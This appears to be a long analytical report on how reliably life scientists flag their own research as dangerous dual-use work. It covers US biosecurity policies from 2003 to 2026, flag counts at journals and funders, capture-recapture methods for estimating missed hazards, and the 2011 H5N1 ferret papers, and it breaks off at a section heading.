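# How reliably researchers flag their own work as dangerous

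## What self-identification is and how its reliability can be measured

Self-identification is a rule under which researchers are the first to decide whether their own work counts as hazardous. If they decide that it does, other people review it and may ask for changes, attach conditions or stop it. Otherwise, the work usually goes ahead without further review. Journals and funders have used such rules for biological research since the early 2000s. Some machine learning conferences have asked authors to describe the possible harms of their papers, and AI companies judge for themselves whether a new model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection.

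The rule starts with the researcher because a biologist knows an experiment's aim months before anyone else hears of it, and no agency could read every protocol in every laboratory. This also makes the rule hard to check, because the researcher who didn't flag a project is the person best placed to say whether it should have been flagged.

In biology, the central category is dual-use research of concern, life-science research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, traces the term to the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. Because nearly all life science could serve some harmful purpose, the board in 2007 singled out research that could "reasonably" be expected to produce something directly usable against public health, agriculture, the environment or materials.

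Institutional biosafety committees do much of the local checking. They review work with engineered genetic material, and often other biohazards, at a university or research institute. Current US guidelines require institutions supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to register such a committee if they work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material (summarised in NIH, 2026). A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), open for comment until October 2026, would widen the scope to all biohazards.

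In AI, a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. The developer's decision about whether a model has reached that level, called a threshold judgment, is self-identification by a company instead of a laboratory head.

### Noticing, matching, reporting, reviewing

A hazardous project gets scrutiny only if four steps succeed. The researcher has to notice the hazard, match it to the definition in the rule, and report it, and then somebody else has to review the report. If each step worked four times in five, only about 41% of hazardous projects would get through all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

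The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced earlier U.S. dual-use policies in July 2026. It requires the lead scientist to determine, before applying for federal money, whether the work is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research, the policy's term for research that makes a biological agent more harmful in listed ways. The scientist attests to the answer in writing, the institution certifies it, and the funding agency checks for anything they missed.

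When researchers fail to notice that their work is dangerous, the cause is mostly ignorance. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed 127 researchers at a prestigious US university who manipulated DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. They asked how often a typical scientist in the field should consider a given risk, and how often the respondent actually did so. Of the 24 postdocs, students and staff who answered about deliberate misuse, one considered it at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should. The most common answer in that group was that they had never considered it. Some 70% of respondents had received training about laboratory accidents, 13% about deliberate misuse and 7% about the release of dangerous information.

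Only four of these people worked at the second-highest level of laboratory containment and none at the highest, so many who answered "never" may have had little to notice. Greene and colleagues reply that risky research need not involve a dangerous pathogen, because computer models of viral function and studies of immune regulation also have some potential for misuse. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that in Switzerland, scientists who handled harmful infectious agents described biosecurity as a regular topic in their laboratories, while participants from other fields rated awareness as low, including among biosafety officers and institute managers. Researchers therefore probably notice risks best where the hazard is already well known.

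A researcher who sees a possible harm still has to decide whether the rule covers it. The 2026 policy defines "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research as work that "could potentially" lead to one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, with significant negative consequences for society. Under a separate definition, an outcome has potential if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no figure for this likelihood, so two honest virologists could easily attest to opposite answers about the same experiment. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favour tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would complicate the rules. CIDRAP's *Feds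 shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported a different complaint from the American Society for Microbiology, that the categories are too broad and will impede work on infectious disease.

Matching projects against a definition has a further problem, which better wording would not fix. Science is cumulative, and a single paper seldom adds much to earlier work. Rappert points out that critics of a flag can nearly always answer that previous papers had already suggested the result. A definition applied to one project at a time therefore suits a sudden breakthrough better than a line of research that becomes dangerous through small additions.

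Scientists have reasons not to report risks in their own work. In the Stanford-led survey, most respondents thought that career pressures discouraged scientists from considering risks of any kind, and only seven thought that the pressures encouraged it. Respondents rated the burden of dealing with information risks higher when writing up a project (3.29 on a five-point scale) than when designing it (2.39). Under the 2026 policy, a scientist who flags a proposal must do a risk-benefit analysis. If the agency wants to fund it, the proposal also needs a mitigation plan and a federal review that should take up to 90 days. A proposal that meets the full definition cannot get federal money.

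Under the policy, a deliberately false attestation, or a failure to recognise and report dangerous work that emerges during a project, can also lead to a loss of eligibility for federal life-science funds for up to five years. This threat should make people report what they have noticed, but it is less clear whether it makes them notice more.

Some researchers notice a hazard and deal with it privately. Rappert cites a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in which nearly one in six respondents had changed something about their research because they were worried about bioterrorism, such as whether to do it or how to communicate it. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and worried people may well have been more likely to answer. Still, the survey suggests that a good deal of concern is never reported on a form.

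Review, the last step, can fail because the reviewer is too agreeable or lacks the necessary expertise. Members of biosafety committees often know little about who might misuse a result or what those people could do. According to Rappert, reviewers also tend to assume the benefits of research but ask for proof of the risks, so they decide doubtful cases in the researcher's favor. The 2026 policy forbids conflicts of interest on the institutional review entity, the local body that weighs a project's risks and benefits once the researcher has flagged it. But that body is part of the researcher's own institution and writes its risk-benefit analysis with the researcher.

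Even competent and strict reviewers will miss hazardous projects that nobody sent them if they see only what researchers send, though they can still rule out harmless projects that they receive.

### What a low number of flags proves

Rappert's title is a question about why publishers, funders and laboratories rarely identified any research as being of concern in the decade after these rules began. There may have been little dangerous research, or there may have been plenty that the rules missed. The counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and showing why requires three quantities.

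The referral rate is the share of all projects, papers or proposals that somebody flags for further review. The catch rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of hazardous work that somebody flags. A false alarm is a harmless project flagged as hazardous. An institution can calculate the referral rate from its own records, but to calculate the catch rate it would need to know how many projects are hazardous, including those that nobody flagged.

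Suppose a funder has 10,000 projects, and its researchers flag 20 of them, all correctly. The referral rate is 0.2%. The catch rate, the share of hazardous projects that get flagged, is 80% if 25 projects are hazardous but only 4% if 500 are. The funder's records would be the same in either case, so it can't use them to tell how well the system works.

False alarms also mean that a high referral rate doesn't prove safety. The number of flags includes harmless projects flagged by mistake as well as hazardous ones. If a funder's referral rate doubles, it may have caught twice as many hazardous projects, or it may have frightened 20 people with harmless projects into filling in a form.

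Having experts review only the flagged projects can't show how many dangerous projects researchers failed to flag. Epidemiologists know this problem from hospital databases, where a diagnostic code serves as the flag. Tassi, le Meur and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, reviewed 19 studies that tested such codes against a better source, usually a medical expert reading the patient's file. Seven of the studies included samples made up only of patients whom the code had marked as infected. Such samples show how many flags are correct, but give no information about infected patients without the code.

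Checking a random sample of the unflagged projects would help show how many hazardous ones were missed. Suppose a reader who can reliably recognise a hazard checks 100 of the example's 9,980 unflagged projects, chosen at random. If only five hazardous projects were missed, the reader will most likely find none. If 480 were missed, the reader should find about five, and the chance of finding none is below 1%. A fairly small audit can therefore tell a good system from a terrible one, but it would take a much larger audit to tell a system that flags 80% of hazardous projects from one that flags 60%. The 2026 U.S. Government policy allows an independent federal review body to randomly audit up to 25% of all negative attestations each year, but sets no minimum.

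### Estimating the misses from two lists

Where nobody has drawn a random sample, outsiders have sometimes gone through the same body of work and listed the projects that worried them. Their list can be compared with the researchers' own list using capture-recapture, a method that ecologists developed to count animals and epidemiologists later adopted. An ecologist nets some fish, marks them, puts them back and nets again later. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

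With hazardous projects in place of fish, the formula is:

total = first list × second list ÷ overlap

Suppose that authors flag 20 projects as hazardous, outsiders flag 30, and 6 projects are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100 hazardous projects, so the authors caught an estimated 20% of them. The same rate can be calculated without the formula, because the authors flagged 6 of the 30 projects that outsiders found. The two lists together name 44 different projects, which leaves an estimated 56 on neither.

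The estimate is unreliable when the counts are small. With an overlap of 5 instead of 6 the total would be 120, and with an overlap of 1 it would be 600. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* attributes its wide margins of error to the low overlap between its three patient registers. *Hepatitis A surveillance* applied a corrected version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, to two sources of case reports. In the example, the corrected formula gives (21 × 31 ÷ 7) − 1 = 92, with a 95% interval from about 46 to 138. The catch rate could then be anywhere from about 14% to 43%.

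That interval accounts for sampling error alone. It is valid only if every project on the lists is actually hazardous and the lists are independent, meaning that authors flagged the projects outsiders found at the same rate as those outsiders missed. Neither condition is likely to hold for dangerous research.

False alarms push the estimated total up. Suppose that 15 of the outsiders' 30 projects are harmless and that no author flagged any of those 15. The overlap is still 6, so the right estimate is 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50 hazardous projects, and the authors' catch rate is 40%. Using all 30 entries would give 100 projects and a catch rate of 20%. According to Tassi and colleagues, when only one list contains errors, the estimated total is too large by a factor of one over the share of that list's entries that are correct. In one of the studies they reviewed, experts confirmed just 36% of the hospital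 records coded as mucormycosis, a rare fungal infection, so without a correction the estimate of all cases would have been nearly three times too high. The researchers there could remove false entries by reading the patients' files, but no comparable record settles whether a research project is dangerous.

Famous cases have the opposite effect and make the estimated catch rate too high. Both authors and outsiders are likely to spot an experiment with a notorious virus, and both are likely to miss an odd result in an obscure plant pathogen. Suppose there are 500 hazardous projects, 20 of them notorious. Authors flag 10 of those 20 and only 10 of the other 480. Outsiders flag 12 of the 20 and 18 of the 480. Even if authors and outsiders choose independently within each group, their lists should share about 6 of the notorious projects and almost none of the rest. The lists again have 20 and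 30 entries with 6 in common, so the formula again gives 100 hazardous projects and a catch rate of 20%, but the true rate is 20 out of 500, or 4%.

So the same three counts can come from a catch rate of 40%, 20% or 4%. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. If someone has removed the false alarms from the lists, it seems fair to treat the estimated total as a minimum and the catch rate as a maximum, because the more likely kind of dependence is that the lists focus on the same famous cases. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* similarly uses an estimator that gives a lower bound, because milder cases of whooping cough were expected to escape testing and reporting.

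A worse problem arises when one list is the source of the other. Suppose a committee sees only the 20 projects that researchers send it, and agrees that 15 are hazardous. Every entry on the committee's list is also on the researchers' list, so the formula gives 20 × 15 ÷ 15 = 20 hazardous projects in all and a catch rate of 100%. The figure is worthless because the committee had no chance to find hazardous projects that the researchers hadn't sent. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured". An ecologist would make the same mistake by holding back some fish from the first net and counting them in the second.

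Tassi and colleagues recommend using at least three lists, because a third lets an analyst begin to test whether the other two are independent. Jones and colleagues show that estimates from three lists can still be unreliable when people pass from one list to another. They used records of 192,551 problem drug users in England who appeared in at least one of three sources (drug treatment, arrests for possession, and probation). The courts and police were known to refer people to treatment. Several statistical models with different assumptions about how the sources depended on one another fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total number of users ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. When prison records were added as a fourth source, the best-fitting model gave an even less plausible estimate of 1.6 million.

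Choosing between such models requires knowing how the lists were compiled. An article on workplace deaths in Norway, *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, quotes an earlier judgment that neither independence nor an equal chance of being on a list "can be directly tested". For research hazards, it would help to know whether the outsiders had seen the authors' flags and whether both groups had read the same newspaper stories.

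### Evidence that can stand in for the truth

Since nobody has a complete list of hazardous projects, every judgment about self-identification rests on some substitute. Four kinds are available.

The most direct way to measure reliability is to have a second reader, anyone other than the researcher, judge the same work independently. Second readers are most informative when they also read work that nobody flagged and don't know what the researcher decided. Even then, their judgments can't be treated as the correct answer. A doctor checking a diagnostic code has the patient's laboratory results, but a second reader of a research proposal has a few pages of plans and must guess what unknown people might one day do with the outcome. The second reader also often knows less about the experiment than its author does, so when the two disagree, the researcher may be right.

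Later incidents are harder to dispute as evidence. In late 2011 two laboratories submitted papers on how a modified H5N1 bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets, and the US advisory board at first recommended withholding details. A controversy like this can show that a safeguard came late or that a concern went unrecognised, and investigators can then ask who knew what. It cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar projects went unnoticed. Chance also partly determines which projects become incidents. A 2001 Australian experiment that made mousepox deadlier caused alarm for years, but Rappert reports the researchers' argument that earlier work by others, and their own later work, had also indicated how to make viruses more lethal and drew little reaction. An absence of incidents is even weaker evidence, because misuse may be secret or take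 years, and Greene and colleagues cite surveys and interviews suggesting that many life scientists fail to report even laboratory accidents.

When experts disagree about which work is hazardous, there may be no correct answer for the researcher to give. Greene and colleagues mention a then forthcoming study in which experts differed widely over what fraction of synthetic biology has dual-use potential. Suppose one expert would call 25 of the funder's 10,000 projects hazardous, another would call 500 hazardous, and both accept all 20 of the projects that researchers flagged. The catch rate is then 80% by the first expert's standard and 4% by the second's. An audit could not remove that gap until the definition was settled. Wide disagreement also limits what anyone can fairly demand of researchers, who can hardly be more consistent than the people checking them.

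Finally, someone can ask the same researchers about the same projects again under a stricter rule, as the US government did in 2025 when it looked for dangerous gain-of-function work among projects already under way. The research is the same in both rounds, so if the number of flags rises from 20 to 200, for example, the increase must come from how the researchers were asked. Some of the additional 180 projects may be hazards that people overlooked or kept quiet about. Others may fall only under the new definition, and some will be flagged defensively by researchers who think their work is harmless but fear for their funding. Someone has to read the 180 projects to find out how many there are of each.

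## Biology journals and funders that looked for dangerous papers and proposals, 2003 to 2014

In early 2001 the *Journal of Virology* published work by Australian scientists who were trying to make a contraceptive to control rodents. They had added a mouse immune gene to mousepox virus, and the new virus killed both vaccinated mice and mice with natural resistance. Mousepox is no danger to people, but the same technique might make smallpox deadlier. Holtcamp (2012) points out in *One Study, Two Paths* that neither the researchers nor the editors had access to classified information about smallpox that might have helped them judge this risk.

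After the anthrax letters of 2001, journals began to look for dangerous papers. In early 2003, 32 editors, most of them at American journals, agreed that an editor should ask for changes to a paper or reject it if "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits". According to a summary in *Dual dual-use research of concern*, the editors also held that papers must contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. Removing a dangerous method could therefore make a paper fail that standard.

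Later in 2003 a committee of the US National Academies proposed catching such work before it began. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that biosafety committees should review. These experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, hide it from diagnostic tests, or help someone turn it into a weapon.

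### Few flags, and few from authors

Over the next decade journals and funders flagged very little. Rappert collected the counts below, and the rates follow from them.

| Who looked | What they looked at | What they flagged | Referral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after the 2003 statement | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 sent for extra biosecurity review | 0.02% (1 in 5,300) |
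| Nature's publisher, 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 with dual-use potential | 0.04% (1 in 2,600) |
| Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, to the end of 2006 | Grant applications (no total given) | 3 | Unknown |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Grant applications (no total given) | 2 | Unknown |
| NIH, early 2012 | 785 projects using high-consequence pathogens or toxins | 10 classed as dual-use research of concern | 1.3% |

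Nature's publisher did not reject any of its 28 papers for their dual-use potential. The Wellcome Trust decided that, on balance, none of its first three proposals was a concern, and it turned down the later two on scientific merit.

These counts are poor evidence of how readily researchers flag their own work, because other people seem to have done most of the flagging. At the microbiology journals, referees could alert the editor to a problem by ticking a box on the review form, according to the magazine *Science Editor*. The Wellcome Trust identified its cases itself. Rappert doesn't say who identified the 28 papers at *Nature*'s publisher. *Science* and *PNAS* did ask authors to identify their own work as possible dual-use research of concern, but Rappert gives no count for either.

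The journals' counts are in one respect better evidence than a count of self-reports would be, because referees could catch dangers in papers whose authors had seen none. But referees usually work in the author's own field and may well miss the same dangers.

The microbiology journals should have received far more work on dangerous microbes than a publisher covering all of biology, yet they flagged papers half as often. With only three flags, the difference could be due to chance, and the two publishers counted slightly different things, but there is no sign here that flags rose with the amount of pathogen research. At NIH, all ten flagged projects were among the 381 at outside institutions, and none was among the 404 in NIH's own laboratories. At the outside rate, NIH's laboratories should have had about ten, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Either the work was different or it was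 judged by a different standard.

### What researchers said when asked directly

In the 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents had changed their research over worries about bioterrorism. The survey also asked members to classify their current work. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* gives the answers of 1,376 active researchers. Of these, 215 (16%) thought their research had dual-use potential, and 82 (6%) said it fell into one of seven categories that the US advisory board had adapted from the 2003 list.

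The respondents weren't typical of US life scientists. A quarter said they had worked at some point with microbes or toxins on the government's list of dangerous agents, while the survey's committee estimated that fewer than 10% of US life scientists could legally work with them at the time. Past work and legal exemptions may explain part of that gap, but people who had handled such agents were probably also more willing to answer. Even if nobody else among the 10,000 invited scientists did research in the seven categories, the share would be 82 in 10,000, or 0.8%, about 40 times the referral rate at the microbiology journals.

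One figure counts scientists and the other counts papers, and a scientist with one project in the seven categories may write ten papers about other things. That would explain some of the difference but probably not all of it, since this work should be more common in microbiology journals than in the life sciences as a whole. Editors and referees probably applied a much stricter test than the seven categories and flagged a paper only if it already looked alarming.

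The wording of the question also affected how many researchers flagged their work. Of the 82 who placed their work in one of the seven categories, 30% did not consider it dual-use. They may have been right, because the categories were only meant to pick out work for a first look. But simply asking researchers "is your research dual-use?" would have missed these roughly 25 people, whom a list of the categories would have found.

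A list of categories can also miss dangerous work. In 2005 *PNAS* published a mathematical study of how a terrorist could poison the US milk supply with botulinum toxin, although the US health department had asked it not to. The National Academies observe that the study would fit none of the seven categories, which cover laboratory work on microbes and toxins. An author who checked the list honestly would therefore have had nothing to declare.

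Some authors did not need a list to recognise that their work was dangerous. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that, by their account, no existing antitoxin could neutralise. They raised the danger themselves, consulted several federal agencies, and withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until someone developed a treatment. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that authors deposit sequences in a public database. The US advisory board took no part. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, praised the decision and knew of no earlier case in which a life-science journal had withheld data for security reasons. The danger was especially easy to recognise, though, because botulinum toxin was already a notorious poison.

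### Was there little to find?

Rappert suspects that the counts are low in large part because reviewers judge one experiment at a time, take the benefits of research for granted, know little about possible attackers, and rarely publish the outcomes of their reviews.

Reviewers who assume that research is beneficial will seldom reject a paper, but they could still flag many papers and then approve them. This assumption therefore explains why Nature's publisher rejected none of the 28 flagged papers better than it explains why only 28 were flagged. Ignorance about attackers better explains the small number, because a referee who cannot imagine how someone would misuse a result has no reason to flag the paper.

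When reviewers judge experiments one at a time, they flag dangerous work late as well as rarely. In 2005 scientists published the rest of the 1918 pandemic flu virus's genetic sequence in one paper and described reconstructing the virus in another. Journals reviewed both papers and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Rappert points out that these papers came at the end of a long line of funded and published research, so anyone could have questioned its direction years earlier. Reviewers who saw only the final papers had much less left to decide.

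Because outcomes were not published, even insiders disagree about what happened. A study of 127 editors-in-chief found none who had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone. But Nightingale, in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, recalls an editor who told a 2008 meeting that her journal had rejected two papers, one involving smallpox virus and the other a model of airborne anthrax attacks. The smallpox paper was published elsewhere after its author refused to change it. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* also mentions an editor persuading authors to remove or change details on several occasions, although Casadevall and colleagues had heard of no redaction before 2013. The number of interventions was therefore somewhat higher than Rappert's counts, though nothing indicates that it was large.

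The best evidence that there was little to find comes from reviewers who read other researchers' work whether or not anyone had flagged it. Holtcamp describes two such screens by NIH investigators. In one, Molly Stitt-Fischer and colleagues read 3,444 annual progress summaries from 2009 and marked 2.9% as having dual-use potential. In the other, Megan Morgan and colleagues read 734 registration documents that researchers had sent to NIH's biosafety committee between 2004 and 2008. They marked 1.6%, about 12 documents, as possible dual-use research of concern, but after a closer look decided that nobody could readily use any of these to harm the public.

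Finding no truly hazardous work in 734 documents is reassuring, but the journals could still have missed most of the dangerous papers they received. If 0.4% of all such documents described hazardous work, a sample of 734 would have about a 5% chance of containing none. At that rate, the 74,000 submissions to Nature's publisher would have included about 300 hazardous papers, more than ten times as many as the publisher flagged. Morgan's team may also have shared the assumptions that Rappert criticises, and so cleared some projects that a stricter reader would not have.

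Rappert's strongest evidence on the other side is that flags stayed rare even as the US government added billions of dollars for biodefence research after 2001. Much of the money went to civilian institutions, for just the sort of work that might raise concern. This growth in funding makes it hard to believe that only one paper in several thousand deserved a second look. It's weaker evidence that many papers were too dangerous to publish, because research on a dangerous microbe can be harmless.

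According to Rappert, the low counts up to 2007 led the US advisory board to expect "few" cases of dual-use research of concern, and so to expect that lead scientists could screen their own projects quickly. If the counts were low because people had missed cases, the board was relying on failed checks to justify a quick one.

### The ferret papers

The bird flu experiments of 2011 are the main exception to this record. They were easy to match to the 2003 list, because making an H5N1 virus spread through the air between ferrets changes its transmissibility and arguably its host range. Even so, the formal security review began only after Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had finished their experiments and submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

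Counting this as a failure of self-identification would be unfair, because when the papers arrived, successive US administrations had still not acted on the advisory board's 2007 proposal that lead scientists screen their own projects. The Congressional Research Service (2012) blamed flaws in the existing federal mechanisms for identifying such research and weighing its benefits against security. The case doesn't show how either scientist would have answered if he had been asked to screen his project before he started.

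The board started so late that it had few good options. In December 2011 its 23 members voted unanimously to remove key details from the papers and share those details only with researchers who needed them. But no international system existed for sharing them this way, and no agency would take on the job, board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp. Export-control law was another obstacle. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. It cited new information that made the work look less dangerous and more useful. One member complained in a leaked letter that the board had been looking for a way out of a difficult situation.

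The board's members agreed that the two papers needed review, which is all a flag is meant to achieve. But even with security clearance and months to study the papers, they ended up divided over what to do with one of them. The dispute led to a new US policy that moved the first check to the funding stage.

### What journals, preprint servers and funders ask now

Few journals were ready to catch dangerous papers. Holtcamp reports on a survey of 400 randomly sampled life-science journals by the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues. Of the 155 journals that replied, 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and nine (5.8%) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term. Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

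Large publishers now ask authors for more information, but often it is about what someone else has decided. Under Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, authors should disclose whether their study is subject to consideration as such research "where relevant regulations exist", and name the authority that approved it. An author in a country without such regulations may have nothing to disclose, even if the result is dangerous.

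The American Society for Microbiology relies more on its own staff and editors. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe software that searches each manuscript for worrying words, including the names of listed agents, and a checklist of questions for editors about listed agents and increased virulence. The editor-in-chief examines flagged papers, sometimes with a committee that includes current and former members of the US advisory board. As of 2023, the society's journals had never rejected or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns.

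In September 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought publishers, editors and a preprint publisher together to compare their methods, including author declarations. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* lists differing definitions and gaps in researchers' awareness among the remaining problems. It also warns about alternative publication routes, which the rejected smallpox paper's author had used.

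Preprint servers, where scientists post papers before peer review, are the easiest of these routes. Richard Sever, a co-founder of the biology server bioRxiv, is quoted in *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening* as saying that screening for dangerous papers "already happens to an extent". In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) consider the existing measures weak and largely ineffective for preprints. Even the disclosure form that several journals tried between 2017 and 2019 gave authors only a free-text box, with no set way to explain how the risk had been assessed.

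Sharma and colleagues also tested a language model as a second check. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous agents, methods and policy terms, which left 2,361. GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these and flagged 11.4% on at least one of nine criteria for dual-use research of concern. If that share held for all 2,361, about 270 preprints would be flagged, or 0.5% of the total, which is more than ten times the referral rate at Nature's publisher.

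Many of these flags may be false alarms. The researchers did no large-scale check against human judgment, and they did not give the model the methods sections, where dangerous detail would usually be. A second model gave the same kind of papers an average score of 0.19 out of 5 across all the study's criteria, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the number of flags depends heavily on the model used. The study provides better evidence that someone can cheaply screen every preprint than that one in 200 is dangerous.

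Some tools leave the judgment entirely to researchers. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) presents a Dutch government questionnaire with 15 questions, such as whether a project might increase a microbe's virulence. A researcher who answers "yes" or "unknown" to any question should talk to a safety adviser. The website stores no answers for security reasons, so its makers cannot know how many users find a risk or how many should have found one.

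UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated in June 2026, requires applicants to British public funders to identify any risk of misuse or accidental harm when they apply. Reviewers must also raise their own concerns, so a proposal can get a second look even if the applicant saw no problem. UKRI promises that declaring a risk will not prejudice the funding decision, whereas under the 2026 US policy a scientist who flags a risk can lose the grant as a result.

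## The US rule that asked investigators to flag their own research, 2012 to 2025

In March 2012, the same month the advisory board reversed its position on the ferret papers, the US government adopted its first policy on dual-use research of concern. It required federal agencies to look for such research among the projects they already funded. Under a second policy, issued in September 2014, scientists assessed their own research first, and their institutions then reviewed it. Both policies used the same definition and the same short list of agents, which NIH's *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014) explains to researchers and reviewers.

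### From a listed microbe to a risk plan

The 15 entries on the list were botulinum toxin and 14 microbes, including Ebola virus, the anthrax and plague bacteria, and highly pathogenic bird flu. A lead scientist who worked directly with any of them had to notify the institutional review entity straight away, even if the experiment seemed harmless.

The scientist also had to say whether the work could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce any of seven effects. Five of them, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, largely overlapped with the National Academies' 2003 list. The other two were making a host population more susceptible and bringing back an extinct agent.

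The review entity, a group of at least five people, then checked the agent and decided for itself whether any of the effects applied. If none did, the review ended. Otherwise the group judged whether someone could directly misapply the results to cause serious and widespread harm. The institution had 30 days to report the outcome to the funder. If the project met the definition, the institution had 90 days to draft a risk plan with the funder, which then had 60 days to finalise it. A plan could change the experiment, add security measures or set terms for communicating the findings. The government expected most of this research to go ahead.

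For listed agents, then, the 2014 policy relied less on the researcher's judgment than its reputation suggests. Scientists only had to know which microbe they were using, and they nearly always do. A second reader reviewed the harder question of effects even when the scientist's answer was "none", so a dangerous project could still be reviewed if the researcher didn't see how it might be misused.

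The policy still had two weaknesses. The NIH guide warned that reviewers may be more used to assessing the benefits of research than its risks, which is close to Rappert's complaint about journal reviewers. The policy also relied on scientists to notice if a cleared project began to produce one of the seven effects, and to submit it again. It did not provide for yearly review of projects without a risk plan.

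### What the forms ask

NIH's optional template for the 2014 policy begins with a checklist of the 15 agents. The scientist then names the funding source, lists the laboratory's staff and the dates of their dual-use research training, and ticks any of the seven effects that apply, with an explanation for each. According to a note on the form, the scientist must submit it whether or not any effect applies.

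A later form, the University of Notre Dame's *Principal Investigator Self-Assessment of Category 1 and 2 Research Activities*, follows the broader policy of May 2024. In the first part, researchers state whether their work involves, or could reasonably be expected to result in, a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and whether it would make such a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. The second part covers a much longer list of agents and nine possible outcomes. Researchers whose work probably falls under the second part also go through 14 statements about misuse, including one about whether someone with little technical skill could exploit the results.

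A researcher who answers "no" at the decisive points sees the words "form complete". The instruction to email the form to the biosafety office appears only after a "yes". If researchers follow the form literally, the office receives no negative answers, so it can't count them or check a sample. It could count the flagged projects, but would need other records to work out the referral rate.

### What a list catches and what it misses

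A list works best on cases like the ferret experiments. The 2014 policy listed highly pathogenic bird flu and included greater transmissibility among its seven effects, so under it both projects would have gone to a review entity before they began.

The policies would not have covered the mousepox experiment, because mousepox was not on the list. They also excluded weakened strains (unless an experiment restored their virulence), work with only the genes of a listed agent, and computer studies. Research on an agent's health impact was also excluded, and one of the guide's examples is modelling the effects of a toxin. The 2005 paper on poisoning the milk supply would therefore again have fallen outside the rules, this time because of an explicit exemption.

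No coronavirus was on the list either. Adding a new pathogen to a list can burden the people responding to an outbreak, as GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) shows for a separate, longer list of "select agents", whose possession the government regulates. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress.) Officials told the auditors that listing the virus behind COVID-19 would impose extra reports and inspections on the clinics and laboratories that were diagnosing and treating patients. The law let the government waive those requirements in an emergency, but for at most 60 days. A new pandemic virus may therefore stay off a list just when many laboratories are starting to work on it.

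The government kept the 2014 list short because many institutions had never done such reviews, and it wanted them to begin with the agents most likely to cause mass casualties or serious economic damage. It promised to consider a wider scope later, and institutions were free to review more.

The 2014 policy also covered only institutions, including companies, that took any federal funds for life science. They had to follow it in all their work with the 15 agents, even privately funded work. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

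### How many projects were flagged

Officials told the auditors for GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) that from December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the listed agents. Adding the yearly figures together would count multi-year projects more than once.

The number of these projects that were dual-use research of concern is not public. The 2012 policy required each funding agency to report three totals to the White House: projects with a listed agent, those among them likely to produce a listed effect, and those that met the full definition. These totals would show how many projects each step of the process filters out. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, sent such a report in December 2024 but did not publish the totals.

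The only public count for NIH is from early 2012, when 10 of 785 projects with dangerous pathogens or toxins met the definition. At that rate, 200 to 300 projects would include three or four. The real number could easily be several times higher or lower, because the 2012 search covered a different set of projects and took place before institutions had review entities.

GAO recommended that HHS publish more about its risk reviews, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. Officials at two HHS agencies supported publishing general information, while officials at the Food and Drug Administration said they did not publish it because nothing required them to. GAO found that HHS's written procedures were broadly consistent with federal guidance on assessing risk, but it did not examine whether agencies followed them, so its report is not evidence that reviewers caught what they should have.

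### Four reviews of enhanced pandemic pathogens

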